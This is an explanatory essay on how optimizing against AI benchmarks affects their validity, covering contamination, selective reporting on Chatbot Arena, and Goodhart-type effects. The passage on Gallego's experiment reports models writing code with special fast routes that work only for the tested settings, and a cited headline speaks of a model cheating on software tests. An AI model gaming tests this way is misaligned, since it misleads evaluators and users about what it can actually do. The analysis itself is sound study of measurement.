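# Optimization against benchmarks and the validity of AI measures

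## Benchmarks, validity and the laws of Goodhart and Campbell

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare and rank AI models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmark scores shape decisions about which models to adopt and what to work on next, so developers have good reason to build models that score well. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, two observations from the 1970s about statistics and targets, suggest that a score becomes a worse guide to what a model can do when developers pursue it. Whether this happens to AI benchmarks, and how far, is a question about measurement.

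*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had paid for ambitious AI projects and then struggled to tell whether they had made progress. In the late 1980s DARPA settled on a procedure called the Common Task Framework. The agency published data for one concrete problem, let research groups build systems from that data, and scored the systems on further data that the groups had not seen.

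That division between training data and test data is still the core of the method. A model learns from the training data, and researchers keep back the test data to check what it learned. A model could get every training example right by memorizing it, so only success on new examples is evidence that it learned anything more general. The task in MNIST, a well-known benchmark from 1998, is to identify a handwritten digit in a small greyscale image. Current methods get about 99.87% of the test images right, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

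Large language models have blurred the division between training and test data. Developers train them on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public internet, where benchmark questions also circulate. Test items or their answers can end up in the training data, a problem known as contamination. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, expect this to happen even when developers act in good faith.

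### From a score to a claim

Suppose a model answers 85% of the items on a mathematics test correctly, and its developer announces that the model is good at mathematics. This claim goes beyond the score in two ways.

It assumes, to begin with, that the model would do about as well on other questions of the same sort. This part is ordinary statistics. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the result of a test as an average error over its items:

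$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D_e$ the test set, $x_i$ a question and $y_i$ its correct answer. The function $\ell$ is the scoring rule; on a right-or-wrong test it gives 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so a score of 85% is an average error of 0.15. The test is meant to estimate the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, which is the average over every question that the same source could have produced. The estimate is sound if the test items are independent of the model, which rules out training on them, if they are independent random draws from the same distribution, and if there are enough of them. With 1,000 items, a score of 85% has a margin of sampling error of roughly two percentage points on either side. Adding items shrinks that margin but does not fix a test whose items the model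 was trained on.

The announcement also assumes that questions of this sort represent mathematics as a whole, which no sample size can establish. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Here that is a capability, meaning what the model can do over the whole range of tasks that the benchmark is meant to represent. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the inference as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$. The measurements $M$ of a set of models $F$ yield the conclusion $I$ only together with further assumptions $A$, which someone has to defend.

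Psychologists and educational testers call this the problem of validity. One school treats validity as a property of the test, so an intelligence test is valid if intelligence causes its scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka instead follow Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, namely the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from it. The same score can therefore support a modest conclusion without supporting a broader one. The procedure is to state the conclusion precisely, list the conditions under which it would follow from the score, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

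Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems in arithmetic, to be a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions. Its creators also described it as a probe of informal reasoning, but that claim is harder to support. A word problem requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic, so a wrong answer may come from a failure in any of them, and a high score doesn't show how well the model would reason about anything other than arithmetic. Even the narrower claim needs some caution, because models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which Bean and colleagues read as a likely sign of contamination. Their review also discusses AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems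 with awkward numbers.

### How often benchmark papers defend their claims

GSM8K is one of the better cases. To find out what is typical, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522. They kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

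About half of the papers, 53.4%, offered some evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Even an author's suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions could count as evidence, so this figure is a poor guide to how many papers made a good case. While 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. That leaves about four in ten benchmarks with a definition that specialists broadly accept. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether a model's lead was due to chance. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

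Agreement between reviewers was moderate on the 46 papers that two of them read (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the broad pattern would hold even if they were off by a good deal.

A benchmark may work well even if its paper fails to defend it, so Desai and colleagues examined the scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, and compared the resulting model rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate capabilities and the benchmarks capture them, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Often, however, rankings agreed about as strongly across capabilities as within them. Accuracy rankings on BBQ, a social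 bias benchmark, were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

This result makes it harder to treat a score as a measure of the specific capability it is named for, though it also has a milder explanation. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and across that range the large models may beat the small ones at everything. The benchmarks could then measure overall ability quite well but fail to separate its parts. Under either explanation, many benchmark scores give only loose support to the claims people attach to them, even when nobody has trained toward the tests.

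### What a developer can do with a benchmark

A benchmark that ranks finished models can also guide the development of new ones. Developers can optimize against it at no fewer than four points while building a model.

- **Choosing training data.** The developer trains small models on different mixtures of text and keeps the mixture that gives the best scores. If a benchmark consists of school mathematics, the winning mixture will probably contain plenty of it.
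- **Tuning.** Training involves many settings, and so does the way a user's question reaches the finished model. The developer can try variants and keep whichever scores highest.
- **Building practice tasks.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. A developer who knows that a benchmark asks for repairs to faulty software can build thousands of similar repairs to practise on, without copying a single test item. The name for this is training on the test task.
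- **Choosing what to release.** A project produces several candidate versions, and the developer publishes the one with the best results. Some of its lead will be luck, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to lie above the true value.

None of these four uses requires dishonesty, and some of them improve models. Practice at repairing software may well teach a model to repair software. But all four let the test influence the model, and the statistics above assume that the model and the test items are independent. Bean and colleagues describe the same effect across a whole field. Researchers keep the techniques that do well on a popular benchmark, so over the years the surviving techniques come to suit that test, even if every team has kept the items out of its training data.

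### Goodhart's sentence

The best-known source of the suspicion that targeting a measure spoils it is monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target the quantity of money in the economy. There are several ways to count money, depending on which bank deposits are included, and each country picked the count that had had the steadiest relationship to national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In an account that circulates online as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway. But he noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the counts that the banks had chosen as targets.

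At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, Charles Goodhart concluded that a regularity seen in past statistics tends to break down when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The bank published the conference papers the following year and lists his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first text to mention Goodhart's law.

Goodhart calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The observation also has a weakness. A central bank that selects the measure of the money supply with the steadiest record is partly selecting for luck, so that measure would tend to become somewhat less steady even if nobody changed their behaviour. Goodhart's explanation does involve behaviour, and it overlaps with the Lucas critique, an argument in economics about how people respond to a change of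 policy. He adds that authorities that have set a target want to report success, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it.

### Campbell's two laws

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view while asking how to tell whether government programmes work. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) offered "pessimistic laws", which later writers quote as a single law. He argued that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

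Campbell's example from policing shows how a target can corrupt both a measure and the work it is meant to measure. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could make the rate misleadingly high by not recording complaints until they had solved them. They could also raise it in a way that corrupted justice itself, by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, on the evidence Campbell cites, some that he had probably not committed.

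Campbell's clearest case came from schools in Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to how far each child's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Most people thought this scandalous, but Campbell noted that people still disagreed about whether it was acceptable to coach children on similar items from other tests. AI developers now face both cases. Contamination resembles teaching the answers, and training on the test task resembles coaching on similar items. Campbell thought that achievement tests may be valuable indicators when teaching aims at general competence, but that once the scores become the goal of teaching, they no longer show how well educated the pupils are, and they "distort the educational process in undesirable ways". Researchers later tested this claim in American schools.

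The laws of Goodhart and Campbell describe a pressure on measures that some institutions appear to withstand. Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and knew of apparent exceptions. The American cost-of-living index, for example, already influenced political decisions but seemed to him relatively immune to distortion, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

Accounts differ slightly on whether Goodhart or Campbell had the idea first. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that Campbell arguably has precedence, and he did present a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats the two discoveries as independent.

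### Strathern's paraphrase, and what it leaves out

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was rewording Hoskin (1996), *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, which had restated the law a year earlier as the rule "that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, examines the official scrutiny of British universities and argues that such audits endanger the institutions they examine. That concern is close to Campbell's, but the famous sentence does not mention harm to institutions.

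The three formulations imply different things about a benchmark. A model's score on a mathematics test might rise from 60% to 85% after months of practice on similar questions, while its true success rate over the whole range of such mathematics rises from 60% to 75%. The score would then overstate the model's capability by ten points. If practice had also weakened the relation between scores and capability across models, that would be a Goodhart effect, in which a proxy becomes less reliable once people optimize it. The model would still have improved, and the score might still rank it correctly against its rivals, but Strathern's sentence, read literally, implies that the test should be discarded.

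Campbell's second law concerns harm to the process that a measure is meant to monitor, which the numbers in this example do not show. The developer might have used those months of practice for work that would have made the model better at mathematics in general. If so, the benchmark has harmed the model's development, and it would have done so even if the final score were perfectly accurate.

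## The argument that competition makes AI measures invalid

Goodhart and Campbell wrote about banks, police forces and schools. The argument that applies their laws to AI starts from competition between developers and concludes that AI measures in general are invalid. It has five premises.

1. A score indicates a capability only through a relation that people have seen among models whose developers did not train them toward the test.
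2. Developers gain from high scores.
3. Some ways of raising a score cost less than raising the capability.
4. Developers will therefore use the cheaper ways, and the relation between score and capability weakens.
5. Any replacement test that matters will become a target in turn.

The conclusion is that AI evaluation cannot become a stable measurement science, one whose results keep their meaning from year to year.

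Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give a forceful version of this argument. They hold that a benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the capability it is supposed to detect. Developers weaken that correlation when they train on public data that includes the test items, report results selectively or tune a model to please human raters, and the score then "increasingly measures the optimization process itself". They are also confident that nobody can design a test of reliable performance under changing conditions without the test becoming a target. They mostly take for granted what developers gain and what the shortcuts cost (premises 2 and 3).

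In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) describe validity as an economic input that progress and strategic optimization use up, so someone has to keep spending resources to replace it. According to *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), an influential benchmark may end up measuring how familiar a model is with the benchmark's structure.

### Three conclusions of different strength

People who call a benchmark invalid may mean that its scores are too high, that it ranks models in the wrong order, or that no test could measure the intended capability for long. Koyejo draws a similar division in *Compass and certificate* by asking which property of a benchmark survives: "the ordering, the level, or the construct". The construct is the capability the test is meant to measure.

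Write the score of model $i$ as $s_i = q_i + d_i$. Here $q_i$ is the model's true success rate over the whole range of tasks, and $d_i$ is the discrepancy between the score and that rate. Suppose model A has a true rate of 74% and model B 70%. If practice on the test adds six points to both discrepancies, both scores are too high, but A still leads by four points. If practice adds six points for A and twelve for B, B leads by 82% to 80%. The order of two models flips when

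$$d_B - d_A > q_A - q_B.$$

If every model's score is inflated equally, the rankings don't change, and neither does the correlation between score and capability. By Landgrebe and Smith's own criterion, a benchmark on which every model gains ten undeserved points is therefore still valid. Inflated scores imply wrong rankings only under a further assumption, which is not among the argument's five premises.

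| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What else it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Levels are too high | 2, 3 and the first half of 4 | Score and capability have a common scale |
| Rankings become wrong | 2, 3 and 4 | Discrepancies differ between models by more than the true differences |
| No lasting measure is possible | All five | No way of making tests can keep ahead of the targeting |

The evidence on the extra assumption about rankings is mixed. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that one family of language models can seem better than another because its developer trained it more on the test task. Koyejo notes that models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on a new test set that researchers built for ImageNet, an older benchmark of labelled photographs, but their ranking stayed almost the same.

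### Saturation, faulty tests and cheating

Several other problems also make benchmark scores less informative, and critics often add them to the case against competition. Each can arise without it.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score about the same, usually near the top. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of sixty widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation. Honest progress is enough to cause this, as it probably was with the handwritten digits of MNIST. Esposito and Zhang's model keeps the two causes of decline apart. They write a benchmark's power to tell leading models apart at time $t$ as

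$$B_t = \sum_j \omega_j\,\phi(\theta_j - c_t)\,(1 - z_j).$$

Item $j$ has a weight $\omega_j$ and a difficulty $\theta_j$, and $c_t$ is the capability of the best models. The function $\phi$ peaks when difficulty matches capability, since an item that every model passes or every model fails can't be used to tell which is better. $z_j$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become, through contamination or optimization. Saturation is a rise in $c_t$, and it can destroy $B_t$ even when every $z_j$ is zero. The argument from competition is about $z_j$. A harder test fixes saturation, but it does little about targeting if developers can practise for the harder test too.

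Faulty tests result from how a benchmark is built and maintained. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents, and found defects in 28 of them. In one task, the checking code rejected any solution that changed the database file, although the instructions did not forbid this. Other tasks had broken because software or websites they relied on had changed since release. Repairs could raise an agent's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, although the two weakest agents lost accuracy. The rankings of 19 agents before and after the repairs agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean identical order. Tests that reject good answers make scores too low, whereas the argument from competition predicts scores that are too high.

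A developer who cheats by training on a benchmark's answers gets a higher score, but only that score becomes invalid, and the remedy is to catch the developer. The argument from competition is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that training on the test task "is not a malpractice".

Landgrebe and Smith's leading example mixes several of these problems. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks taken from public projects. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that a strong model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working solutions, which lower scores. The audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests contamination and would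 raise scores. But the tasks and their solutions were public, so they could have entered the training data without anyone targeting the benchmark.

Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer, offers better evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's claim about competition. Some developers privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best result.

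### Scores that get their meaning from the task

Central banks could infer something about national income from the money supply only because the two had moved together in the past. We don't need to study a correlation to interpret a typing test, because someone who types 80 words a minute in the test can type 80 words a minute. Premise 1 treats every benchmark like the money supply.

Many AI benchmarks are closer to the typing test. In what Freiesleben and Zezulka call the standard case, researchers use a model's score only to estimate how it will do on further questions from the same source. That estimate doesn't depend on a relation observed across other models. If the questions are also a fair sample of work that people want done, training a model for the test also trains it for the work, and some benchmarks are designed to use this.

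A defender of the argument can reply that a developer who keeps tuning against the same items breaks the independence that estimate assumes. Announcements of high scores also tend to make broader claims. Freiesleben and Zezulka require evidence that the items cover the task and that the results agree with other ways of testing it before they accept ImageNet scores as a measure of image classification in general.

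The reply supports premise 1 for broad claims about capability, though not for every score. It also makes it harder to blame competition, because nearly half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered no evidence that the test measured what it was meant to. For those tests, competition can hardly have destroyed a relation between score and capability that nobody had established.

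### What a higher score costs

Developers almost certainly value high scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach the top of evaluations such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. It is less clear how much a high score earns them. In interviews that Koyejo describes, practitioners of every kind used benchmarks to compare models, but those in product and policy work often judged the benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions. An inflated score also brings less reward when customers run their own trials. A defender of the argument can reply that even a small reward is enough incentive if inflating a score is cheap.

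Whether it is easy to raise a score without improving what the test measures has to be checked for each test. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models write programs for graphics processors in 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. A search loop kept each new version only if it beat the previous one on a few test settings. Gallego then ran each final program on a setting the search had not used. Of the 53 programs that had gained at least 5% in speed on the test settings, 16 showed no such gain on the new setting or gave wrong results there.

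In nine of the sixteen failures, the model had tuned the program to the settings under test. One program by Claude Opus 4.7 contained a fast route for the only case that the test settings covered. It ran at about eight times the speed of the starting program on those settings, but at 0.9 times its speed on the new setting. Nobody had told the models to cheat, and nothing in the loop distinguished general improvements from narrow ones. Two of the sixteen programs failed only because the new setting already pushed the hardware to its limit, leaving no room for a gain.

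In the same experiment, the harm done by a shortcut depended on the test. The other 37 gains carried over to the new setting. On one task, the models made the program between 4.8 and 27 times as fast, even when the new setting used different arithmetic. In three tasks, the instructions had accidentally revealed the final setting, and some models wrote a special route for it. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the search, all four of these special routes disappeared. The 30% failure rate describes programs selected by a search loop, so it does not carry over to language models trained by companies. But the experiment does establish that selection by itself can produce gains specific to the test, and that the test's designer can make such gains harder to get.

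Developers can also drift toward a benchmark without taking shortcuts. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which six developers compete for funds and customers. Each model has six capabilities, including coding, safety and communication, which each benchmark weights differently. The benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do. Developers learn that investing in what the benchmarks reward raises scores faster than investing in what customers need, and published scores move away from customer satisfaction. The models do gain coding ability, but customers want a different mix of capabilities. Dave and colleagues built this mismatch into the simulation and present it as a source of hypotheses, so the simulation shows that premises 2 to 4 are consistent with each other, but not whether they hold in the real market.

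Even when developers raise scores in the easier ways, premise 4 is too strong if it means that a score soon stops being informative. In Gallego's experiment, a gain under heavy selection was still more likely than not to be general, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the effect of strong optimization depends on how extreme the discrepancies can become. The defender's best answer is that a customer who sees only the score cannot tell a general gain from a narrow one, and that a known 30% failure rate would be much easier to accept than an unknown one.

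### Stable tests and stable procedures

An examination paper is useless as a test once pupils have seen it, but an examination board can keep producing usable papers for decades because it keeps the same syllabus, rules for writing questions and checks on difficulty. The board has a stable procedure, which is a fixed way of making, checking and retiring items that may each be useful only for a short time. This differs from a stable test, which is a fixed set of items that people reuse.

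*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) sets out the ideal of a stable test, which an organization builds once and reruns on every new model. Premise 5 is a serious objection to that ideal. But it does not rule out a stable procedure for producing fresh tests, so the conclusion that no lasting measure is possible doesn't follow. A fresh test would mislead in the same way as the old one only if past targeting raised scores on the new items without improving the capability itself.

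Several projects already have written procedures of this kind. The *AI Transformation Gap Index* (2026), which uses benchmark scores as one of its inputs, drops a benchmark at the next annual revision once the five leading models average more than 90% on it. Its rules set conditions for the replacement and require a 90-day overlap so that the old and new series can be joined. *FutureBench* (2026) recommends rerunning an old set of questions and reporting a new set separately, because new questions change the difficulty. *EnigmaForge* (2026) follows the principle that "nothing needs to stay secret because nothing is fixed" and generates its puzzles by computer, each with a provably unique solution.

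A formal result in Gallego limits how much a search can inflate its score by using feedback from a test. If the search has received $k$ bits of feedback from a pool of $N$ test items, for example $k$ answers about whether one candidate beats another, then with high probability the score exceeds the true average over all such items by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{k/N}$. Each further round of feedback loosens that limit, and renewing the pool with fresh items resets $k$ to zero.

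The defender can answer that developers will target the procedure that generates the items. A public puzzle generator supplies unlimited practice material, and a model might learn everything about that kind of puzzle and little else. Fresh items do not prevent this, since $\sqrt{k/N}$ limits only the error in estimating performance on puzzles of that kind. The objection is good against narrow procedures, but it weakens as the range of possible items widens, because a model that can handle anything the procedure might produce has acquired most of the capability the test was meant to measure. The dispute therefore depends on how much of the capability a procedure covers, which will differ between, say, arithmetic and scientific research.

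Cost is the other difficulty. Esposito and Zhang argue that an informative item has to be about as difficult as the best models can manage, and that few experts can write such items. They assume that an item's cost rises faster and faster with its difficulty, and they use data on more than a thousand credentialed professionals from micro1, a commercial platform, to show that this expertise is paid more. Benchmark producers also capture only part of the social benefit, so in the model they spend too little on validity. A good procedure could therefore fail for lack of money. This is a weaker claim than that no good procedure is possible, and Esposito and Zhang recommend public funding, transparent procedures and a protected, regularly renewed pool of items. Their assumption about cost also fits expert-written questions better than tasks whose answers a computer can generate and check.

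Landgrebe and Smith come close to accepting a stable procedure. They call continuously refreshed benchmarks "partial remedies" for contamination. They also predict that machines will fail on unfamiliar material in tests that are held out, continuously renewed and resistant to optimization. Those failures would count as evidence only if the tests were valid, which is hard to reconcile with their confidence that every such test will become a target. Perhaps they mean that a test can expose failure but can never establish reliable success in all future conditions. They base this on the claim that human intelligence and its surroundings are complex systems that no mathematical model can capture, so past data are no guide to how an AI model will cope. That argument, if correct, would hold even if no developer had ever trained toward a benchmark.

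## Four ways a score and a capability come apart

Premise 4 of the argument is that targeting a score weakens its relation to capability. This can happen in several ways, and the remedy depends on which one is involved. For example, a second test can expose a lucky score, but it does nothing about a model that has learned to produce whatever the scorer rewards. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

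"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" describes a regulator, meaning anyone who selects or steers things by a measure. The regulator cares about a goal $G$ but can see only a proxy $M$, and accepts whatever reaches some threshold on $M$. For a benchmark, $M$ is a model's score and $G$ is its capability. The regulator may be a customer choosing a product or a developer choosing which version to release.

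### Regressional: high scores contain good luck

In the regressional type, the proxy is the goal plus random noise:

$$M = G + \text{normal}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

Selecting for a high $M$ therefore means selecting partly for high noise, even if the noise favours no particular model and nobody changes their behaviour.

Take a group of comparable models whose capabilities have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. Let the discrepancies between score and capability have a mean of 0 and also a standard deviation of 5, and let both be normally distributed and independent of each other. If one of these models scores 90, its expected capability is

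$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s = 90] = 70 + \frac{5^2}{5^2 + 5^2}\,(90 - 70) = 80.$$

The score is 20 points above average. Capability and discrepancy vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of those 20 points. The chance that the model's capability is 90 or more is about one in 400. If the test were more precise, with discrepancies that had a standard deviation of 2, the expected capability would be about 87. These figures assume a normal distribution. If very large discrepancies are more common than that distribution predicts, a top score can be even weaker evidence of high capability.

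Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A model that scores 90 is still probably more capable than one that scores 80, but the relation between score and capability is weaker among the top scorers. Across all the models in the example, the correlation between score and capability is 0.71. Among the top-scoring tenth it is only 0.38, because models with such similar scores differ mostly in ways the score doesn't capture. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect the most basic of their four types, and unavoidable with any inexact measure.

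Some of the noise may recur from test to test. On a test of 1,000 items, the choice of items gives a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points for a model that gets 70% right, so most of a five-point spread would have to come from something else, such as how well each model handles the test's format. We should expect the model that scored 90 to score about 80 on a fresh test if the discrepancy is pure luck, and about 90 again if it is lasting. Its expected capability is 80 either way.

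The calculation also needs the right comparison group. When a model is much larger than its predecessors, their average of 70 is the wrong starting point, and its score of 90 may mostly reflect real progress.

### Publishing the best of 27 variants

A developer can exploit luck by testing many variants of a model and publishing only one score. If $N$ variants are equally good, with capability $q$, and the noise in each score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best score is

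$$q + \sigma\, m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. The best of 27 equally good variants therefore scores about two standard deviations of noise above what any of them deserves.

Meta tested 27 private variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this by analyzing two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They counted ten private variants from Google in the same period and none from academic groups. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release. Singh and colleagues couldn't see those scores, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained from the testing.

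Instead they ran a trial. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Cohere submitted two identical copies of one of its models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. On Arena, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. Even so, four other models ranked between the two copies. Cohere also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in its internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

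Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the effect is small. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks toward zero as new votes come in. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, and that the paper's larger gains come from a simulation whose spread Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily.

The objection to the simulation is good. The paper is also inconsistent about the result, which is a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points for ten in another. The trial allows a better estimate. If a margin of 20 points is a 95% interval, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 20. Arena's figure of an 11-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 5, which is plausible if each variant receives more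 votes. Either gain is far below 100 points but enough to pass several close rivals.

The overlap between the margins does not rule out the selection problem, because identical copies would be expected to have overlapping margins, and a developer free to choose which score to publish would still choose the 1069.

Arena also argued that private testing helps developers find their best models. This is true when the variants' true scores differ. Suppose the true scores and the noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of 27 variants would appear about 28 points better than the average variant, and about 14 of those points would be real. A reader who sees only the winning score can't tell how much to discount it, because that depends on how many variants the developer tried and how much they differed.

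Developers can make a similar choice without changing the model, by choosing among harnesses. The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools and scoring code. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research organization Epoch AI found that one model's score on a science test ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the settings. On a set of software repair tasks, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A developer who reports the best score from several harnesses has an advantage over one who reports the score from a standard harness. Much of that gain would appear again in a retest with the same harness, but a customer who uses different software may not get it.

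### Extremal: the relation fails outside the familiar range

An extremal Goodhart effect occurs when selection pushes a proxy to values where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. People may have learned only a simplified relation, which Manheim and Garrabrant write as $M = G + G'$. Here $G'$ is an error that is small in the range people have observed and larger beyond it. The relation itself may also change at some point $a$:

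$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

They give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Its readings are good evidence of wind damage in ordinary weather but poor evidence in a hurricane.

Mistakes in a benchmark can create a point above which a higher score no longer indicates a better model. If the answer key to a 100-question test is wrong on ten questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90. To score 95, it must match the key's wrong answers on at least five questions. Below 90, a higher score usually means a better model, but above 90 it suggests that the model has learned the key. Real benchmarks can have this problem too, since OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject working solutions.

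Tests of long tasks provide a documented case. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It gives the model software tasks that take skilled people anything from minutes to many hours. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

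An estimated time horizon of two hours is based on many tasks both shorter and longer than that, but an estimate of 100 hours depends on a few very long tasks and the assumption that success falls with length as it does among shorter tasks. METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours, a limit that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. A model can pass this limit through real improvement alone. Such a result is best read as evidence that the model's capability is beyond what the test can measure.

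### Causal: raising the score by another route

Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone, but the causal type requires an intervention, in which someone changes one of the things that produce the score. If the proxy and the goal are indirectly linked, this change can raise the proxy without raising the goal, or it can alter the correlation between them.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where a regulator may intervene, one of which is a shared cause of the goal and the proxy. In their example, a teacher's students take two tests with correlated results. If the teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on both tests may rise, but the correlation between them will probably fall because the students now differ less in one of the traits that affect both scores.

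A regulator may also act on a step between the capability and the score. Capability normally produces correct answers, which produce the score. A model that has memorized the answers can give them without having the capability. Finally, a regulator may set the proxy directly, as when a teacher alters the grades in the register.

Style can also earn a model a high score on Chatbot Arena. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered the leaderboard in second place, but Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" that differed from the standard model it released. The leaderboard's operators then published more than 2,000 of the submitted version's contests. Its answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The operators said in a statement that Meta should have made clear that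 this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

The leaderboard's style control option adjusts the ranking for features such as length and formatting. With it on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The standard version ranked 32nd when the operators added it, so much of the gap between the two versions must come from something the adjustment did not remove. That may include real improvements in conversation as well as ways of pleasing voters that the adjustment misses. Many models also had nearly the same score, so a modest difference in votes could lower a model's rank by many places.

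Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets. Both his denial and the criticism about style could be true, because a model can be tuned to produce popular answers without using test items. Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

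Answer format can also make a score too low. When Llama 4 came out, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, rejected multiple-choice answers written as "The best answer is A". After the company began accepting them, Llama 4 Scout's score on its combined index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's rose from 49 to 50, though neither model had changed. If Meta had instead trained Scout to use the expected wording, its score might have risen by a similar amount, and outsiders could easily have mistaken this for an improvement in reasoning or knowledge.

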